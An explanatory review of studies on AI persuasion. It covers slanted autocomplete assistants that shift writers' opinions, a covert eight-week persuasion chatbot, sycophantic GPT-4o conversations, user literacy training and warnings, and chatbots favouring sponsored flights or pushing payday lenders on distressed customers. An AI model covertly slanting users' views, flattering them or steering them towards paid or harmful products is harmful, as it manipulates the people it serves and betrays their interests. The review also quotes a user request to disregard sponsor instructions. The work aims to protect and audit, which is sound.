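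Researchers could settle this by comparing strong and weak arguments, as Priester and Petty did, with and without the disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used only one kind of chatbot, so their experiment can't distinguish careful readers from merely suspicious ones.

Participants thought worse of the campaign once they knew its aim, so campaigns that disclose honestly would lose support that dishonest ones keep. They may have been reacting partly to the instruction to conceal the aim, which an honest campaign could leave out. A chatbot that began by stating who it worked for and what it was meant to achieve might lose less support, but no one in this experiment talked to one.

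## Influence hidden in everyday help: writing assistants and an eight-week chatbot trial

Everyone who talked to the campaign's chatbot was there to discuss a policy. People also use AI for tasks where nobody seems to be arguing with them, such as finishing an email, and a slanted assistant might change their opinions while they concentrate on the task. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) named this *latent persuasion* and reported an early experiment on it.

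### An assistant that finishes sentences

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, in reply to a post on a page resembling Reddit. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, powered by the early OpenAI model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they stopped typing for three-quarters of a second. The suggestion appeared in grey, letter by letter. Writers could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another or keep typing.

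The slant came from a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society or, for other writers, why it is bad. The software repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to follow any strong opinion the writer had already expressed. Independent judges found that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

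People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue the assistant's side in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant moved it by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

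Laziness explains only part of this. People wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Posts by people who finished in under 160 seconds were slanted nearly twice as much as posts by those who took four to six minutes, but the slower group's posts were still clearly slanted.

Only 10% of writers whose own view matched the slant disagreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted. More than half of the second group still agreed. Because the question combines two judgements, someone who found the suggestions one-sided but sensible might well have agreed, so more people may have noticed the slant than disagreed. Even those who noticed it may not have seen it as an attempt to persuade them.

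### Warnings that did not help

Two more experiments followed, with 2,582 people in total. The topics included standardised testing in education, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of the experiments, and Science Advances published the work in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

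People again moved towards the assistant's side, both in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or an eighth of the scale. The openly campaigning chatbot moved people by about the same proportion of a 100-point scale, although the two scales may not be directly comparable.

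Jakesch and colleagues had deliberately chosen a topic on which few people have entrenched views. Many people do have entrenched views on the death penalty, so latent persuasion doesn't seem to require that people start without a firm opinion.

Most participants did not realise that the suggestions were biased. The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, neither warning prevented the shift in attitudes, which occurred among people of all political leanings.

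### Missing the influence or writing oneself into a view

One explanation for these results is that people miss the influence because a suggestion looks like help. Suppose Ana is writing to her local paper about school exams and the assistant offers the second half of a sentence. She considers whether it fits what she was about to write but has no reason to ask who wants her to write it, so she doesn't use her persuasion knowledge.

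The other explanation is *self-persuasion*, in which people come to hold a view by expressing it. Self-perception theory, which Jakesch and colleagues discuss, holds that people without firm attitudes work out what they think partly from what they do. After writing five sentences in favour of exams, Ana may conclude that she favours them. People with firmer views may also shift after expressing a contrary belief.

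Both could be true of the same writer, but the remedies would differ. Telling Ana about the influence should help if she hasn't noticed it. But if she persuades herself by writing, she could know about the slant and still come to believe her own letter.

The failure of the warnings seems to be good evidence for self-persuasion, particularly for the warnings given after people had written their posts. But the warnings, which concerned possible bias or misinformation from the AI, could also have failed because they were too vague to act on.

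DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested a more specific warning on 2,144 Americans, who each discussed an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. A short message that the model was biased against their own party reduced persuasion by 28%, and those who read it pushed back more. They learned the direction of the bias from the message and had a reason to resent it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues might have found an effect if they had told writers which side the assistant favoured and who had chosen that side.

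Digital Watch reports another comparison, in which the assistant's suggestions changed opinions more than arguments that people only read. So the information in the suggestions can't be all that mattered. This seems to favour self-persuasion, but it doesn't separate the explanations, because a prepared list of arguments also looks more like persuasion than half a sentence in grey does, and people may have been more on guard when they read it.

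A third result is hard to explain by self-persuasion. According to Particle.news, people moved towards the assistant's view even when they did not accept its text. If the effect depended on writing the assistant's words, people who refused them should have been unaffected. But they might still have picked up an idea and put it in their own words, which could persuade them at least as well. Because people chose whether to accept suggestions, those who refused may also have differed from other writers in how firmly they held their views.

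The posts in Jakesch and colleagues' study leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. If the arguments had gradually convinced the writers, the posts should have leaned further as they went on. This counts against gradual persuasion by good reasons, but it fits both of the other explanations.

A cleaner test would have some people write with the assistant while others watched a recording of the same screen, so that both groups saw the same suggestions. Half of each group would be told beforehand which side the assistant favoured and who had arranged it. If writing the words matters, the writers' opinions should shift more than the watchers' even when both know about the slant. If opinions shift mainly because people don't notice the slant, telling them about it should reduce the shift in both groups.

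### Eight weeks of covert argument

In the writing experiments, people spent a few minutes on a topic the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence over a much longer period. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three treatments:

- a custom-built chatbot that stealthily argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
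- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a two-answer question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The study was large enough to make a sizeable covert effect unlikely. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups would have a standard error of about 0.044. The covert effect could then easily be zero and would be unlikely to exceed about 0.12, a third of the open conversation's effect. This calculation is rough, and adjusting for people's earlier opinions would normally make the estimate more precise.

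The open conversation came at the end, when some of the covert arguments could have been weeks old, so its effect had less time to fade. But fading probably can't explain the whole difference. In the 2025 experiments on political chatbots, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, it would be 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, still about four times the covert effect.

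This is strong evidence against the idea that influence works best when nobody notices it. The persuasion knowledge model partly supports that idea, as does the finding that disclosing the political chatbot's intent halved its effect. But people who don't resist an argument still have to be convinced by it, and a persuader who must stay hidden has to hold back. Salvi and colleagues' book-selling chatbots lost influence when they had to conceal what they were doing, and a chatbot that waits for economic policy to come up has even less opportunity to make its case.

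Some people may have noticed the attempt even though it was covert. A user who saw that her chatbot took the other side every time she mentioned the policy might have discounted what it wrote. Her views would also have shifted only slightly, but the reason would be that she resisted, which has different implications for how to protect people.

### Why the writing studies found more

Jakesch and colleagues' assistant moved opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations in a few minutes, roughly six times as far as the covert chatbot did in eight weeks. The simplest explanation is a difference in exposure, since everyone in the writing experiments had to write about the topic, whereas a person who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may hardly ever mention economic policy.

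A small average could hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose covert arguments moved the people who encountered them by 0.36, as much as the open conversation did, and had no effect on anyone else. An average of 0.034 would then mean that only about 9% of the group had encountered them. If everyone encountered several, each argument must have had almost no effect. Eight weeks of ordinary use moved the group very little in either case, but in the first case the arguments would be dangerous for anyone who often discusses politics with a chatbot.

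The form of the argument probably matters too. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a single written message. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and champion debaters, and traced the AI's advantage to how quickly it supplies large amounts of information. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. A covert chatbot loses much of this advantage, because a stream of statistics about tax policy would look odd in an answer to a passing question.

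Inattention may also limit a chatbot's influence. Someone writing a post about the death penalty has to decide whether to include each suggestion, while someone who wants help with a household budget can skip a remark about economic policy without considering it. Skipping the remark keeps her from becoming suspicious, but it may also keep her from taking in the argument.

Prior opinions are a less convincing explanation. The covert chatbot always argued against what the user already believed, whereas many people in the writing experiments received suggestions they agreed with. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that people with strong views on defence spending were more likely to resist a chatbot or even move away from its position, while moderates sometimes shifted. Yet the open conversation changed many people's answers on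 the economic policy, so those opinions can't have been very rigid.

Subject matter doesn't explain much either, since the writing assistants moved people on capital punishment, which is hardly an easier subject than economic policy.

The remaining explanation is self-persuasion. People using the writing assistants often put the assistants' arguments into their own posts, while users of the covert chatbot read its arguments but did not have to write them. If unnoticed influence were enough, the chatbot should have had more success. The trial therefore somewhat supports the idea that writing the words matters, but we can't tell how much because the dose also differed.

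### How far the result reassures

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) reaches a similar view in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepting that AI is extremely persuasive in studies but finding no evidence that this has carried over outside them.

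This conclusion is convincing for chatbots that people use for many purposes, but it applies less well to writing assistants. People receive autocomplete suggestions without volunteering for a debate, and someone who writes about politics every day would supply the topic herself. An eight-week trial of a slanted writing assistant would be the natural next experiment.

A shift of 1 point might also matter if it is real. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which campaign advertisements moved people's choice of candidate by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which was itself too small to distinguish from zero. A company whose chatbot had a hundred million users could influence each of them about as much as an advertising campaign does, without buying advertisements. But it would have to slant the answers for weeks without an employee or outside tester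 exposing it, and it might gain nothing.

### Conversations that feel persuasive

People may judge whether an assistant is influencing them partly by how the conversation feels. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The AI's Poker Face*, a study of 616 people in the UK. Most talked aloud for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. A control group only recorded a short statement of their own views.

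The researchers told the model to hold one of two positions if it was tenable, or gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified the transcripts for *sycophancy*, among other things. Sycophancy here means protecting the user's feelings so thoroughly that her opinion goes effectively unchallenged, even when the model disagrees. Participants rated their opinions from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far).

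| Position given to the model | Shift compared with the control group | Conversations with new evidence | Conversations that engaged with the user's reasons | Sycophantic conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" | 98% | 85% | 87% |
| None | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | 73% | 74% | 98% |
| Too far | 0.38 towards "too far" | 88% | 52% | 87% |

Even without a position to argue, the model moved people in one direction, probably because of its own slant. This conflicts with *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, in which models had a detectable effect when told to argue a side but not when left with their natural slant. Ten minutes of conversation on one contested topic may bring out a slant that shorter or more factual exchanges don't.

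When GPT-4o had to defend the view that feminism has gone too far, it often avoided the argument. It addressed the reasons given by 92% of people who already held that view, but only 24% of those who disagreed. It also hedged and changed the subject more. Frantzi and colleagues think the view clashed with the model's built-in tendencies, though they acknowledge that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for it.

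Participants enjoyed these conversations less than those in which the model had no assigned position, and felt that it agreed with them less. They found the model about equally persuasive whatever position it held, even though one version changed their opinions more than twice as much as the others. After sycophantic conversations, participants felt better, thought the model agreed with them more and found it more persuasive, but their opinions did not reliably change any more.

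People rated a flattering model as more persuasive, so they seem to have mistaken a pleasant conversation for a convincing one. If flattery had hidden the model's influence from them, they should have rated it as less persuasive. A satisfied user might overestimate a flattering assistant's influence and underestimate that of a blunter one with better arguments.

The finding that sycophancy did not change opinions is less certain. About nine in ten conversations were sycophantic, leaving few others for comparison. The estimated effect was −0.05 points with a standard error of 0.25, so sycophancy could have moved opinion by about half a point in either direction, more than the model did when it had no assigned position. The researchers also did not control how sycophantic each conversation was. To test whether flattery makes people less likely to notice a slant, they would need to vary the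 flattery while keeping the arguments the same, then ask people which side they thought the model was on.

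## Teaching people to recognise influence, and protections that do not depend on it

People who misjudge how strongly an assistant influences them could perhaps learn to judge it better. Some of the best evidence for such lessons comes from advertising. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) taught students to tell legitimate from illegitimate uses of authority in advertisements. They counted an authority as legitimate only if he was a real expert speaking about his own subject, which ruled out both an actor dressed as a doctor and a real doctor recommending a watch.

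### Showing people that they were fooled

In the first of three experiments, the lesson made advertisements less persuasive when they used illegitimate authorities and more persuasive when they used legitimate ones. In the second, students applied the rule to new advertisements, and the effect was still present a few days later, outside the laboratory.

The third experiment dealt with the *illusion of invulnerability*, the belief that deceptive advertising works on other people but not on oneself. The researchers told some students that they were vulnerable. Others rated an advertisement with a fake expert and then learned that if they had found it even slightly convincing, it had fooled them. This demonstration produced the most resistance to misleading advertisements.

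This is probably because a student who thinks only other people fall for fake experts has no reason to check the next expert, so she doesn't use the persuasion knowledge she has. But she can't easily explain away a rating she wrote down herself a minute earlier.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) similarly argues that people learning about AI need to experience its failures, not just read about them. It draws on inoculation theory, which holds that practice with weak examples of manipulation prepares people for stronger ones. Its evidence comes from other fields, such as the finding that writing misinformation in the game *Bad News* built more resistance than passively seeing examples did.

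### Two lessons about voice assistants

In *The impact of persuasion literacy training on anthropomorphization, privacy, and self-determined interactions*, Markus, Baumann and Pfister (2025) tested two online lessons, each about 25 minutes long, on assistants such as Alexa and Siri.

The first lesson, taken by 36 students, explained why people treat technology as human. It opened with a 1944 film of moving geometric shapes, which viewers tend to see as characters, then covered the risks of trusting a human-sounding assistant. The second, taken by another 34 students, covered the design features that make assistants seem human, traits such as loneliness that make users susceptible to them, and ways to resist. Students also analysed cases, such as an assistant that uses praise and questions to prolong a conversation so that the user reveals more about herself.

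The students answered the same questions, on scales from 1 to 5, before and after the lesson. An asterisk marks a change that could be due to chance.

| | Lesson on human-like technology | Lesson on persuasion tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness that assistants can persuade and sell | 2.75 → 3.21 | 2.98 → 3.73 |
| Seeing the assistant as intelligent, intentional and self-reliant | 3.64 → 3.47 | 3.74 → 3.71* |
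| Trusting it with private information | 2.29 → 1.96 | 2.35 → 1.92 |
| Willingness to reveal personal information | 2.38 → 2.19* | 2.43 → 2.40* |
| Feeling in control of one's privacy | 2.23 → 2.23* | 2.04 → 2.42 |
| Reflecting on one's use of the assistant | 3.61 → 3.58* | 3.45 → 3.70 |
| Believing that one can avoid its influence | 3.42 → 3.00 | 3.62 → 3.35* |

Both lessons made students more aware of persuasion and less trusting, but neither reliably changed how warm or lifelike they found the assistant. Only the second lesson, which taught ways to resist, made students feel more in control of their privacy and reflect more on how they used assistants.

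After the first lesson, students were less confident that they could avoid an assistant's influence. Markus and colleagues had predicted the opposite, but Sagarin and colleagues' results suggest that losing this confidence may be useful. We don't know whether it helped these students, because nobody tried to persuade them of anything afterwards.

The study also had no comparison group, so some of the changes may have come from answering the same questions twice or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find. It recorded what students said about their privacy but did not measure what they told an assistant. About half of the students used voice assistants less than once a month or never, so they had few habits to change.

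### Playing the part of a language model

A more recent study, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), did test people against a persuasive chatbot. It had Americans spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a text, imitated model answers, then chose which of two acceptable answers would earn a higher reward. They also saw examples of stereotypes and manipulation, and produced persuasive messages about losing weight. A comparison group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

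The researchers then randomly assigned the 274 participants to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4o. One asked for donations to the charity Save the Children, one tried to get money without naming a specific cause, and one helped people book a hotel while prioritising "featured" hotels. The payments were imaginary, but the researchers told participants to treat them as real.

| What the chatbot promoted | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the training |
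|---|---|---|
| A donation to charity | 75.9% (41 of 54) | 69.2% (36 of 52) |
| A payment for no stated cause | 32.4% (11 of 34) | 26.2% (11 of 42) |
| A featured hotel | 60.0% (27 of 45) | 44.7% (21 of 47) |
| All three together | 59.4% (79 of 133) | 48.2% (68 of 141) |

After adjusting for differences such as education and experience with AI, Fan and colleagues estimate that the training lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 4% to 65%, so the benefit could be large or trivial. The effect was not statistically significant in any of the three scenarios on its own.

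It is unclear how the training worked. Trained participants rated their knowledge of AI higher (55.2 points out of 70, against 51.4), mostly because they felt they understood how companies build and train it. They were not reliably more confident that they could notice or prevent AI's influence on their decisions. Neither their ratings of their own knowledge nor their trust in AI predicted who gave in to the chatbot. The study therefore gives some evidence that training reduces persuasion, but little that it does so by helping people recognise influence.

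### Discrimination and general distrust

The training made people less likely to give both to a charity and to a chatbot with no cause. Refusing all advice would protect people from every misleading recommendation, but they would also lose the benefit of good advice. A successful lesson should make people less likely to accept misleading advice but no less likely to accept sound advice.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people receive misleading advice about mattresses and another 100 receive sound advice. A person chooses well if she rejects the misleading advice or follows the sound advice.

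| | Follow misleading advice | Follow sound advice | Good choices out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60 | 80 | 120 |
| Training that produces general distrust | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Training that teaches discrimination | 40 | 80 | 140 |

General distrust prevents 20 bad choices but also 20 good ones, so the total stays the same. If a study tested people only on misleading advice, the two kinds of training would appear equally successful.

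General distrust does harm when most advice is sound. If 900 of 1,000 people receive sound advice and the same percentages apply, untrained people make 760 good choices (720 by following sound advice and 40 by rejecting misleading advice). General distrust reduces this to 600, while the ability to tell sound advice from misleading advice raises it to 780.

Sagarin and colleagues' lesson passes this test because it made honest advertisements more persuasive. In *Creating Critical Consumers*, Sagarin and Cialdini describe the aim as motivating receptivity by teaching resistance. People who can tell real experts from fake ones can more safely trust the real ones.

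Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their training seems to have built general resistance. The imaginary payments are slightly more encouraging. Including people who paid nothing, the average payment to the charity was about $47 after the video and $50 after the training, while the average payment to the chatbot with no cause was about $20 after the video and $11 after the training. Trained people may have distinguished between the two when deciding how much to give. But only 22 people paid the chatbot with no cause anything, so a few large payments could have produced this pattern.

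### Warnings and tags

A short warning can reduce persuasion and takes less time than a lesson. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) briefly warned some participants that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that models may present only one side of an issue. All 3,208 participants then talked to a chatbot instructed to shift their political views. The warning reduced the shift by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

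In one of the two experiments, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference. A general warning can therefore work. This makes it less likely that the warnings in the writing assistant experiments failed because they were too vague, and somewhat more likely that they failed because of self-persuasion.

The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, which fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the protection was specific to political persuasion. But a person can trust AI as much as before and still discount everything in the conversation that follows the warning, including the sound parts. The researchers did not test whether the warning made people less willing to accept good advice.

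Software can also recognise some manipulation for people. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat interface that tags manipulative replies, highlights the wording and explains what hidden incentive it might serve. In an early version, people read the tags under each message but mostly ignored a detailed side panel, so the researchers removed it.

They then had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the tags moved 78% less towards that objective. But all the chatbots were manipulative, so ignoring them was always sensible, and the experiment can't show what happens when the interface wrongly tags an honest reply. As Fan and colleagues point out, software still has difficulty detecting subtle persuasion, so such errors would be likely in ordinary use.

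### Asking for a table

People can also protect themselves by changing how they ask, even if they don't notice the influence. Maier and colleagues repeated the simulated flight bookings, in which the chatbot's instructions encouraged it to favour sponsored airlines. They added one of four short requests to the customer's message and measured how often the models still recommended the expensive sponsored flight.

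| Request added by the customer | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

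With the table request, nine of the twelve models never recommended the sponsored flight in 100 attempts. Two did so once each, and IBM's small model Granite 4.0 Micro did so eight times. The request also worked better than an instruction from the company to serve only the customer, which reduced GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%. The table request reduced them to zero.

Someone who always asks for a table doesn't need to suspect anything, and she loses almost nothing by asking an honest assistant for one too. The habit therefore avoids the main problem with general distrust, but it still depends on some education because she has to know beforehand to make the request.

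The table may have helped less than the study's title, *Just Ask for a Table*, suggests. The request also included a rule to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule removed most of the sponsored recommendations even when no table was requested. The rule works for flights that differ mainly in price, but price is hardly a reason to choose a novel. Ana also can't tell a chatbot to pick the cheapest acceptable mattress if she doesn't know what would be acceptable for her back.

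A table can also be incomplete or biased. In these tests the customer's message already listed both flights, so the model had no chance to leave one out. A shopping chatbot that chooses which products to list could omit the best alternative, or fill a "comfort" column with slanted judgements. The tests don't show whether people would remember to make the request or follow the resulting advice.

A comparison also does little to help someone whom the chatbot steers towards a harmful product. When a customer described being in financial trouble, the ten open-weight models promoted payday lenders in 95.8% of attempts, and the two OpenAI models did so every time. Maier and colleagues argue that such a customer cannot shop around, and that only safety training of the model would help.

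### Keeping promotion out of the advice

Companies could protect people who never think to ask for a table. One proposal is to give the model that writes the advice no information about sponsors, and to have a separate system choose an advertisement for a labelled box beside the advice. This would have stopped the flight-booking models from favouring certain airlines, which they did because their instructions named the sponsors.

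Separation would protect even a user who ignored the label, because the payment would not have changed the advice. Labelling slanted advice is a weaker safeguard, since more than half of the readers in the book experiment chose sponsored books despite the labels. But separation would have to cover everything the model reads, including the shop's product catalogue.

Outsiders would also need a way to check that a company had kept its recommendations separate from payment. As with political chatbots, reading the instructions would not be enough, because a preference could also come from training or from the catalogue. An auditor could also ask the same questions many times while randomly changing which company was listed as the sponsor. If the recommendations changed to favour the listed sponsor, payment would be influencing them, regardless of the instructions.

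Such an audit needs careful measurement. Maier and colleagues had three language models classify the same 1,000 replies, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71% depending on the classifier. A company could pass or fail an audit because of the choice of classifier, so auditors should publish their code and the chatbot's replies as well as the result.
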